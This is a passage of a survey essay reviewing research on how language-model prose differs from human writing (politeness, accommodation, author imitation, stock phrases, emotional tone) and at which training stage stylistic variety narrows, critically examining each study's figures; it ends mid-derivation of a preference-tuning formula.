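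The researchers' own figures suggest a smaller problem. They measured the overall difference between two sets of replies with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both sets use each strategy in the same proportion. The divergence was 0.023 between people and models, and 0.286, more than ten times as large, between replies to the worst and best performances. Changing the labeller made at least as much difference as switching between people and models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 labelled the replies before the researchers corrected the labels by hand, and the corrected labels differed from Claude's by 0.026 and from GPT-4.1's by 0.073. The extra hedging may well be real, since an error that affected all replies equally wouldn't create a gap between people and models. But the difference is modest and depends on judgements about what counts as a hedge.

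The models adapted their replies to the speaker's goal at least as clearly as people did. A classifier guessed the goal from the reply correctly about 70% of the time for models and 40% for people, compared with 25% by chance. Human judges also preferred a reply written for the stated goal over one written for another goal 75% of the time when models had written both, and 66% of the time when people had. But the models' replies for the same goal were more alike than people's, partly because the study compared three models at temperature 0 with 156 different people.

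Judges preferred a model's reply to a human's in 66% of trials, and developers use such choices in preference tuning. The models' lead was largest when the goal was to be informative. Neither the wording nor the mix of politeness strategies explained which replies the judges preferred. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the judges sometimes ignored the rating and goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

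### Adapting to a conversation partner

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's words and habits, which linguists call accommodation. A model that always used one style wouldn't do this. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether models accommodate. They took everyday English dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had a model replace one of the two speakers from the sixth turn onwards. They used eight Llama and Gemma models, each in base and chat versions.

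The researchers compared each reply with the partner's last turn. They looked at length, the use of function words such as pronouns and articles, repeated names, and how many words were new. For length and function words, they used the formula

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' figures. If one speaker uses 10 words and the other 30, the similarity is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. As baselines, they used the reply that the human speaker actually gave and a random line from another conversation.

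The models adapted to their partners, often more than people did. Their replies were significantly closer in length to the partner's than the human replies were in 30 of 48 combinations of model and collection, and they introduced fewer new words in 38. Base models adapted most. Chat versions were generally closer to human behaviour, although they repeated the partner's names too often. The Gemma chat models also matched some kinds of function words less than people did.

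Both people and models also wrote turns that were closer to the earlier turns of the speaker they were continuing than to those of the other speaker. This suggests the models kept the two speakers' styles apart, at least when they had examples of both, rather than just copying the most recent turn.

A model can match its partner's language without responding to it. In Blevins and colleagues' study, the largest base Llama underused quantifiers, words like "some" and "many", by about the same amount whether or not its partner had just used one. It seemed to adapt too much because only 27% of human turns contained a quantifier, and a model that rarely used them would usually match its partner by default. A regression of the model's usage on its partner's would have had a flat slope.

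The reverse happened with conjunctions. The largest Gemma chat model used more of them than the human speaker in 47% of turns, and more than its own base version in 59%. This seems to be why it matched its partners less closely, and the difference is mostly a shift in the model's own usage.

The results on length have another weakness. The researchers limited replies to 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, while the average turn in the radio interviews was 48 words long. A model couldn't match a talkative guest even if it had learned to. They also used a temperature of 0.4, which favours common words. The models were joining conversations that people had written, whereas someone chatting with an assistant usually wants information or help, and may not get the same degree of adaptation.

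Blevins and colleagues suggest that models adapt because their original training rewards text consistent with what came before, not because they share people's social reasons for adapting. This would explain why base models adapt most. It also suggests that chat models are sensitive to style, since on most measures tuning lowers their excess sensitivity towards the human level.

### Imitating ordinary writers

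A harder test is whether a model can write like a particular person who isn't famous. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 authors and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The authors were journalists, bloggers, Reddit users and employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails became public. Each model was given five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and was asked to write a new version of that text.

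To judge the imitations, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise each author. The table shows how often the imitated author was among a classifier's top five guesses for imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with random guessing for comparison.

| Kind of text | Random guessing | Gemini, no samples | Gemini, five samples | Author's own writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
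| Emails | 3% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 5% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 5% | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but struggle with informal writing. The result for news is much less impressive, though, because the classifier still recognised 88% of the journalists when Gemini had seen only a summary of what to say and none of their writing. The classifier must have been relying mainly on their topics, as the researchers acknowledge. Giving Gemini writing samples added only 4 percentage points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 25 for blogs and 16 for Reddit.

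A second classifier tested whether the imitation and the original had the same author. It matched about 95% to 97% of news articles when the model had samples, but also 93% to 94% when the model had none. It matched only 17% to 21% of blogs, even with samples. By this test, informal authors are much harder to imitate.

A third test was more favourable to the models. The researchers built a profile of each author from counts of words, punctuation and grammar, then checked whether a text was closer to its own author's profile than to other people's. On a smaller sample, imitated blog posts passed this check 83% of the time, about as often as the bloggers' real posts (82%). For Reddit, the figures were 72% and 74%. In absolute terms, however, the imitations were further from the author's profile than real posts were.

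These results are compatible if the models moved everyone's style in a similar direction but kept some of the differences between people. The imitated posts would then be unlike anything the original author wrote, but still closer to that author's writing than to anyone else's. The classifiers may have failed on such posts because the style was unfamiliar, as with the rewritten texts that Sourati and colleagues studied.

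The imitations were still easy to tell from human writing. GPTZero, a program that detects AI-generated text, classed no more than 54% of any model's imitations as human in each of the four collections. For GPT-4o's news articles, Reddit posts and blog posts, the figure was below 1%. The researchers ran all the models at temperature 0, which may have suppressed some of the imitated authors' quirks.

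Giving a model more writing samples, up to ten, made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text cut recognition of bloggers from 44% to 22% on average across three models. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because such samples show too little of the author's range. Adding up to 50 words from the start of the real blog post raised the share of continuations that GPTZero classified as human from 9% to 22%, but recognition of the author fell from 44% to 39%.

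## Is the destination neutral, or a style of its own?

Detection programs identify most model prose, and many readers find it ornate, gushing or flattering. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* (Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown, 2026) describes writing teachers who sense that something is wrong with such prose but can't say what. This seems a good objection to calling the style neutral, because text in the middle of every scale should be inconspicuous.

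A text can be neutral on one scale and extreme on another. For example, GPT-4o's phrase "The camaraderie was palpable" is grand and literary but neither rude nor intimate.

Prose can be recognisable even when each phrase in it is bland, because a reader may notice a phrase that recurs often. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared about 8 million words by various models with 8 million by people. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.

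### Stock phrases

Massaro found that 89% of the four-word sequences in the human text were distinct, compared with 69% in the model text. People also used 122,758 different words, and the models used 46,260. Misspellings and one-off names could inflate the human figures, so Massaro repeated part of the analysis without words and phrases that occur only once. The most common phrases still dominated the model text more than the human text.

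Some of the repetition may come from the prompts. If several models answered the same request, their texts would share phrases about its topic, and Massaro didn't match the two collections by topic.

A second comparison, between two memoirs, is much weaker. It pairs a 2022 book of ChatGPT output with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, a classic first published over a century ago. The ChatGPT book contains "as an AI" 110 times, while the most common three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times. But an AI's supposed memoir is unusually likely to repeat "as an AI", and few human memoirs would compare well with Adams's.

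Van Nuenen found that rewriting makes the vocabulary within each story more varied, while Massaro found a smaller vocabulary across a whole collection. These findings are compatible because a model can avoid repeating a word within a story and still choose the same words from one story to the next.

### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) looked for the grammatical habits that make LLM writing recognisable. They started with 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and TV and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the author wrote next. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

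GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people. One of its sentences has two such clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The model also used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people, and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. The tuned Llama models showed similar patterns, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates.

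The vocabulary was just as distinctive. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Such words are odd in a news report or an academic paper, though not in a novel. The tuned models also used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people. The true gap may be larger, because crude texts may have been more likely to cause refusals. The researchers dropped nearly a third of the texts because at least one model refused or gave an unusable answer.

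These figures measure a shift in the average and give little information about spread. If a model used participial clauses five times as often as each author did, the standard deviation would also be five times as large, so its texts would vary more on that feature than the originals even though they all sounded like the model.

The writing of newer models is still far from plain. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used rare combinations of words more often than people do. They also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail".

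When Clark and colleagues machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, most of these features became rarer, so plainer wording was available. The comparison with human writing is rougher because, for chat, it uses film subtitles, which differ from conversations with an assistant in more than who wrote them. Student essays on the same assignments are a closer match, and the models still used rare combinations and inanimate subjects more often than the students did.

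A phrase can be rare in human writing and common in a model's, so rare combinations are compatible with Massaro's stock phrases. One example from Clark and colleagues, a coding message that begins "Every behavioral test was verified red", contains a word pair that never occurs in their human reference text but that Claude Opus 5 used four times in one conversation.

### Where is the unchanged level?

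A pull to the midpoint and a pull to a house style both give a slope below 1. They differ in their unchanged level, the point towards which the model draws texts from both sides.

Translation seems to move politeness and intimacy towards a middle level. GPT-4's translations made a rude Japanese comment more polite and an intimate Spanish post less intimate, but each example shows movement from only one side. A model that made everything more polite would have had the same effect on the rude comment, so we need to know whether very polite comments become less polite. Havaldar and colleagues report that translations rarely score near either end for politeness, which supports movement towards the middle from both sides. But their scorers tend to avoid extremes, which would produce the same pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

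Zhao and Hawkins compared the feedback models chose when given no goal with what they chose when asked to be informative, kind, or both. Without a goal, seven of the 11 models chose feedback most like what they gave when asked to be both. The other four, including GPT-4o, were closest to their purely informative behaviour. None was closest to its purely kind behaviour, so flattery was not the default on this task.

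For formality, by contrast, GPT-4's translation of the casual Portuguese warning scored 1.0. The formality labels had no middle value, so a score is close to an estimated probability that a text is formal. A 1.0 means the scorer is confident that the sentence is formal, but the sentence may still be much less formal than a treaty.

Counts of linguistic features, such as van Nuenen's figures for contractions, are better evidence that the destination is fairly formal. In the user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays written with a model had half as many pronouns and 14% more nouns. Passives that don't name who acted are common in academic writing, but GPT-4o used them about half as often as people did, so the destination isn't just academic prose.

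The choice of scale also affects what counts as the middle. Removing the insults from a message moves it to the bottom of a toxicity scale, where the lowest score means "not toxic", but may move it only to the middle of a scale from rude to polite. Perez, Kovač and colleagues found near-zero toxicity after repeated rewriting, which is therefore consistent with a pull towards neutral politeness.

### Too warm or too calm?

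Emotional tone depends on both the model and the genre. Mansfield and colleagues ran a classifier with 28 emotion labels on academic texts and on models' continuations of them. A sentence can have more than one label, so a row can total more than 100%.

| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
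| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

A classifier labelled GPT-4o's academic prose as expressing approval nearly four times as often as people's. GPT-4o wrote, for instance, that a combination of methods "fosters a more nuanced appreciation of the Earth's complex systems". The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, so it may misjudge some academic sentences, but the same classifier was used for both the human and model texts.

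*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that GPT-4o stood out, with an average sentiment of 0.260 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma and 0.160 for Llama. The models generally had fewer negative sentences than people and also fewer neutral ones, which is the opposite of what neutralisation would produce.

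Alex Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, describes GPT-5's emotions as "flattened out". The table only partly supports this, since GPT-5 Mini is close to people on neutral language and admiration but expresses approval about twice as often as people do. GPT-5 Mini is also smaller than GPT-4o, so the drop in warmth may not be entirely due to the change in generation. Developers can evidently make a model more or less warm. Mansfield and colleagues note that when OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's excessive positivity, users complained that it had become less friendly.

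Fiction gives the opposite result. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, finish stories from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a public website. They labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For the *New Yorker* stories, about 29% of the human sentences were neutral, compared with about 45% of the fully trained model's. Conflict fell from about 20% to 7.5%, and surprise and curiosity from about 21% to 13%. Sadness and warmth changed much less.

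The three sources allow a rough estimate of the unchanged level. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of the human *New Yorker* text, 26.5% of the workshop stories and 23% of the website stories. OLMo's figures were roughly 20%, 19.5% and 17%. A line through these points has a slope between 0.1 and 0.2 and gives an unchanged level of about 17%. This is lower than any of the human averages, so OLMo made all three groups of stories calmer rather than drawing them towards the middle of human fiction. The *New Yorker* text, which was the most intense, changed most.

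OLMo may be an extreme case. Li and colleagues also tested tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma on the *New Yorker* stories. The figures for these models were 39%, 35% and 33%, much closer to the human 41%.

Academic prose becomes more emotional and fiction less so, possibly because models favour a level of emotion between the two. The studies used different models and versions of the classifier, so this explanation is only a guess. Using one model and one classifier for both genres would test it.

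In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models had only a description of each user, a classifier could tell their replies from real ones at least 85% of the time. Toxicity was among the classifier's most useful clues for nearly all the models, and words for affection, optimism and positive emotion often differed too.

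These results show that tone helps distinguish model replies from human ones, but not whether the model replies were too nice. The toxicity result measures how much toxicity helps the classifier, and it could help whether the model replies were too toxic or not toxic enough. Toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit after the researchers improved the prompts, but that may just be because easier clues, such as hashtags, had become less useful. Publishing the average toxicity of the human and model replies would show which were more toxic.

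### One house style or several?

Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a text was written by a person or by one of six models, and if so, which one. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. GPT-4o and Llama also differed from people in opposite directions on some features. For example, both GPT-4o models used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while all the Llama models used them less.

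Milička and colleagues call these individual styles "aidiolects", after idiolect, the linguistic term for one person's use of language. They also expect most models to share some "attractors", patterns towards which their writing drifts. Both ideas seem right, since tuned Llama and GPT-4o use nouns and participles heavily but differ in other ways. Styles also change between versions of a model. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

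### Midpoint, house style or loss of spread?

A model can have a house style and also write less varied prose than humans do. Li and colleagues measured this with embeddings designed to represent a text's style separately from its content. Across the *New Yorker* stories, OLMo's endings had about half the variance of the human endings and clustered around a different centre. OLMo's endings were also nearly indistinguishable in style across the three sources. The largest squared discrepancy between any two sources was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for OLMo's, so OLMo mostly failed to adapt its style to the kind of fiction it was continuing. A single human author's stories might also vary less than these, which come from many authors, but OLMo had at least 40% of each story to imitate.

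*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that model writing also varies less than human writing over time in emotion and style, even after the researchers allowed for length and readability. But a person's life changes between one text and the next, and a model with no information about those changes has little basis for varying its tone.

The best description therefore depends on the scale:

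| Scale | Where model text tends to go | Description that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness in translation | Probably the middle | Moderate loss of spread, perhaps around the midpoint |
| Intimacy in translation | Probably the middle | Pull to the midpoint, on thin evidence |
| Formality | The formal, noun-heavy end | House style |
| Toxicity and swearing | Close to none | Loss of spread at the bottom of the scale |
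| Emotion in academic prose | More approving than people | House style that varies by model |
| Emotion in fiction | Calmer than people | House style with low responsiveness |
| Phrasing | Favourite phrases, some of them rare in human writing | House style with less variety across texts |

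## At which stage of training does style narrow?

Base models tend to write more like people than their tuned versions do. Reinhart and colleagues saw this in grammar and vocabulary, and Milička and colleagues saw it on their register benchmark. Something in the later training therefore changes how models write. To locate it, researchers compare checkpoints, saved versions of one model from different points in its training.

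Most of these comparisons measure variety of content, which can change separately from style. A typical study checks whether ten answers to a question state the same thing, or whether ten stories have the same plot. The main exception is *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026), which counts stylistic features.

### Flattening without preference tuning

Preference tuning can't be the whole cause, because older translation systems flattened style without it. Their developers trained them to reproduce human translations, a method whose closest equivalent in a chat model is instruction tuning.

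*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also suggests that no single training recipe explains why content narrows. Annotators judged which of two stories was closer to a third. Stories by models were more alike than stories Reddit users wrote from the same prompts, and this held across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training.

### Mahapatra's comparison of base and tuned models

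Mahapatra studied 13 existing models and four small ones trained for the purpose. Each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts. A program counted 24 features, including semicolons, bullet points, hedges and phrases like "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human text. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is as common in the model's texts as in the human ones. The table shows the average ratio for the four pairs of base and tuned models.

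| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction and preference tuning don't cause the "AI voice". This doesn't follow, because the ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 features, a few of them with enormous values, could easily miss a large change. The Mistral pair also compares a base model from version 0.3 with a tuned model from version 0.2.

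The average ratios are a poor guide to style. The tuned OLMo used section headers about 2,100 times as often as the human text, and this accounts for about 87 of the 104.6 points in its average ratio. But Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, its own training collection, in which headers are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the collection used for the other models. Measured against the Pile, the same output would have a header ratio of about 2.6. Similarly, the models seem to underuse semicolons partly because the Pile contains program code, which is full of them.

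The prompts also affect the result. One asks for "a detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work", and a person answering it would also write "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Part of Mahapatra's explanation is that people mostly ask models for formal explanations, so the output reflects only that part of the training text. Formats such as lists then continue because one bullet point makes another likely. Comparing the output with human essays on the same 15 prompts would show how much of the difference is due to the kind of text requested.

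The paper describes a collapse of entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options), but the comparison of base and tuned models contains only average frequencies. These can show a shift in average style but not a loss of variety. Reinhart and colleagues provide better evidence of a shift because they compared each model's text with the original author's own continuation. Their results suggest that tuning is a cause but don't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning.

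Mahapatra also argues that training objectives matter more than scale. Across the 13 existing models, size correlated only weakly with the average ratio (0.21, p = 0.49), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The evidence about objectives comes mainly from the four small models, which Mahapatra trained with different strengths of entropy regularisation, a reward for less confident predictions.

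### Instruction tuning or preference tuning?

In the first influential comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's outputs less diverse than instruction tuning alone, although the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs. RLHF is the kind of preference tuning in which a separate model predicts the raters' choices. In their summarisation task, both the wording and the embeddings of the summaries became more alike. A workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), found that the two stages have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its finished answers.

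Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate model of the raters. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) concludes that instruction tuning preserves diversity and DPO destroys it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) repeats this conclusion, but Liu's results are less clear-cut.

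Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The number of groups ranges from one, when the answers are nearly the same, to ten, when they all differ. The table shows the average number of groups for two series of checkpoints. Tulu 3's last stage also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

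| Stage | Zephyr | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.28 | 9.46 |
| After instruction tuning | 8.63 | 9.02 |
| After preference tuning | 8.01 | 9.31 |

For Zephyr, instruction tuning and DPO reduced the number of groups by almost the same amount. Liu's case against DPO relies on the number of questions with only one group, which rose from zero to three and then to eight out of 200 (0%, 1.5% and 4%). For Tulu 3, instruction tuning reduced diversity and the last stage restored most of it.

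Liu's entropy figures do support the case against DPO. Average entropy per token fell by about 10% in instruction tuning and by a further 26% in DPO. But instruction tuning can also reduce entropy drastically if it goes on too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model's entropy on mathematical problems was 0.281 after light instruction tuning, 0.184 after a moderate amount and 0.024 after too much. The size of the fall seems to depend on how each stage is run as well as on which stage it is.

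Qwen3 14B had a far bigger drop than Zephyr, from 9.26 groups in the base model to 3.58 in the tuned model, but its developers haven't published the checkpoints in between. Liu also limited answers to 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%.

Liu's main measure mixes wording with content. When Liu grouped Qwen's answers by meaning instead, 79% of 790 questions had only one group of answers, compared with 40% when Liu grouped them by characters. For many questions, the model varied its phrasing while repeating the same answer. Content evidently narrowed more than wording did, though different phrasing isn't necessarily a different tone.

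In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) used computer programs to separate form from content more carefully. Their 108 tasks specified a program's input but left open what it should do. The study treated two programs as having the same content if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs, however different the code looked. Preference tuning made the code's form less varied without reducing the variety of what the programs did. In creative writing, however, it was associated with more varied wording.

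They also found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct usable outputs than base or instruction-tuned models, even when their raw diversity was lower. Some of a base model's diversity comes from failed attempts, so a test of style should discard incoherent text before comparing models.

None of these studies scored texts for politeness, intimacy or formality. A fairly simple experiment could do this by giving every checkpoint of an open model such as Tulu 3 the same requests, scoring many replies to each, and comparing the standard deviations of the scores across checkpoints.

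### Describing a range without producing it

A model can lose variety in its answers and still contain information about the wider range. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the correct split.

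The prompt for this task already contains the answer, which makes describing too easy. The researchers' test with 100 opinion survey questions is more informative. In the usual method, GPT-4o answers as a series of imaginary people with different ages, incomes and so on, and researchers add up the answers. On average, 46% of those answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 22% when GPT-4o estimated the whole distribution directly.

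GPT-4o also gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of person-question pairs. The prompts specified only six demographic traits, and people who share those traits often disagree.

The token probabilities show why a higher temperature doesn't help. A model gives each possible token a score called a logit, and the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at temperature 1. On some tasks the gap between the top two answers exceeded 14, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. Temperature divides the gap, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of

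14 ÷ ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 16.5

The highest setting that OpenAI allows is 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared open models on five simple target distributions, such as a fair coin and an equal chance of each number from 1 to 5. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo 2, this share rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after instruction tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Instruction tuning and DPO had about equally large effects, as in Liu's results for Zephyr. Mistral 7B's share rose from 20% to 45% after tuning, although public descriptions of that tuning mention no RLHF.

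The researchers' best evidence that instruction tuning causes the problem comes from editing model weights. They calculated the change instruction tuning made to each weight in OLMo 2, then added different amounts of that change to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. The error rose from 24% with none of the change to 32% with all of it and 41% with 1.25 times the change. Qwen 2.5 followed the same pattern. Further training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra tokens of non-instruction text did slightly better than the base model.

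The study's tasks all involve numbers, letters and survey answers, not style. By analogy, a model might accurately describe how rude a forum's comments are and still write only mild ones.

### The effect of the chat template

Tuned models usually receive requests inside a chat template, a set of hidden markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without this template. The nine tasks included answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books. The models produced more varied content without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, for example, removing the template doubled the average distance between the embeddings of its endings, from 0.19 to 0.38.

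One of the five models, a version of Tulu 3, had gone through instruction tuning but not preference tuning. Its answers were also more varied without the template in eight of the nine tasks, so this effect doesn't depend on preference tuning.

The particular markers in the template hardly matter. Replacing them with meaningless ones, or with plain user and assistant labels, raised diversity only modestly. The template probably cues the behaviour that the model learned alongside it.

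To test this, Yun and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same examples with and without a template. The version trained without a template gave more varied answers to everyday questions (0.59 compared with 0.46 on one set), but its short stories were only slightly more varied (0.40 compared with 0.36). Its answers also scored higher on a model trained to predict human preferences. Instruction tuning can therefore produce good answers with less loss of variety. Removing the template from a model trained with it lowered the quality of the answers, so some of the variety in the 41 comparisons probably comes from worse answers.

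A small part of the study concerns style. The length, number of sentences and share of content words all varied more when the models wrote news items without the template. Laviosa used the share of content words, a crude marker, in her work on levelling out in translation. It doesn't measure warmth or rudeness, but these results suggest that the template narrows the form of a text as well as its topic.

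If the base model gets a bare prompt and the tuned model gets a template, the format and the weights change together, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Testing the tuned model with and without the template would separate the two effects.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Training data might explain a particular habit better than the stage of training does. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and three commercial models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) write 20,000 stories from requests as simple as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Half the stories had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

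OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the text used to train the base model. Of the 78,958 stories in the data for later training, 3,053 contained at least one of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the instruction tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

The rise is consistent with preference tuning having amplified the habit, but doesn't prove that it did. The 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", so many of the 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses. For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected answers, DPO would have done little to make the model favour them.

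About three-quarters of the stories came from material based on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT wrote many of these stories, OLMo could have learned habits during instruction tuning that ChatGPT had acquired in its own preference tuning. Comparing OLMo's checkpoints would then make instruction tuning look like the origin of those habits.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno more cautiously conclude that word frequency in the training data can't explain why these words dominate the output. They studied names, jobs and settings, which are content, so their result doesn't show where a polite or formal tone comes from. Retraining OLMo without the 3,053 stories would show whether those stories are why it favours the name Elias, and removing examples by tone instead of by name would extend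 the test to style.

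## Why would training favour the middle?

Style can narrow at more than one stage of training, so the narrowing may have more than one cause. A model may default to neutral wording when the tone of a text is unclear. Raters may prefer familiar wording, training may exaggerate small majorities among them, and developers may want a courteous assistant. These causes could all operate at once, but not all of them would push style towards the middle.

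### A best guess when the tone is unclear

Someone who writes "Fine, do what you want" may be relaxed or furious. A translator who can't tell which, and wants to avoid being badly wrong, will choose a tone somewhere in between.

We can work out how much spread this would cost. Suppose the politeness of messages has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that half of the variance in the model's impressions of them is error. If both the politeness and the errors follow bell curves, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is

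guess = 0.5 + 0.5 × (impression − 0.5)

A message with a true politeness of 0.1 then gets an average guess of 0.3, and the guesses have a standard deviation of only 0.14. For the same reason, style scorers tend not to predict extreme values.

If a model instead sampled from its beliefs, and assigned equal probability to the writer being relaxed or furious, it would write a relaxed version half the time and a furious one the other half. In the numerical example, the standard deviation would return to 0.2. But the model would still get the tone of many individual messages wrong, and the slope between source and output would still be 0.5.

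A base model is trained to give each possible next token the right probability, so at temperature 1 its output roughly follows the probabilities it has learned. Uncertainty alone shouldn't flatten its style. Flattening requires something that reduces the possibilities to one answer, such as a low temperature, later training, or a search for the most likely sentence. Older translation programs typically ran such a search, and Troiano, Klinger and Padó found more emotional wording among the candidates that one system had ranked lower.

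Uncertainty about the source explains GPT-4's translations less well. Havaldar and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models successfully classified style in several languages. Their "preserve style" prompt also improved GPT-4's politeness alignment without telling it how polite the source was, so GPT-4 must have detected some of the tone it had been dropping. The newer models that Haznitrama and Oh tested improved more when asked to consider purpose and tone than when given a description of the situation.

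The flattening may instead come from unclear requests. A user who writes "Translate this" hasn't said whether to keep the insults, and a mild version may look like the safer choice. This would explain why a simple instruction helps.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference tuning narrows a model's output because raters tend to prefer more familiar text, independently of its quality. They call this typicality bias, and cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be better and more truthful.

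Their argument uses the standard objective for preference tuning, which Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, also takes as a starting point. Training should maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reward is a score that represents raters' preferences. The reference model is a saved copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for the same answer.

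If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, and π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model, the best possible new model is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the best model because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and this distribution. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

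Zhang and colleagues then assume that the reward has two parts (plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out):

r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

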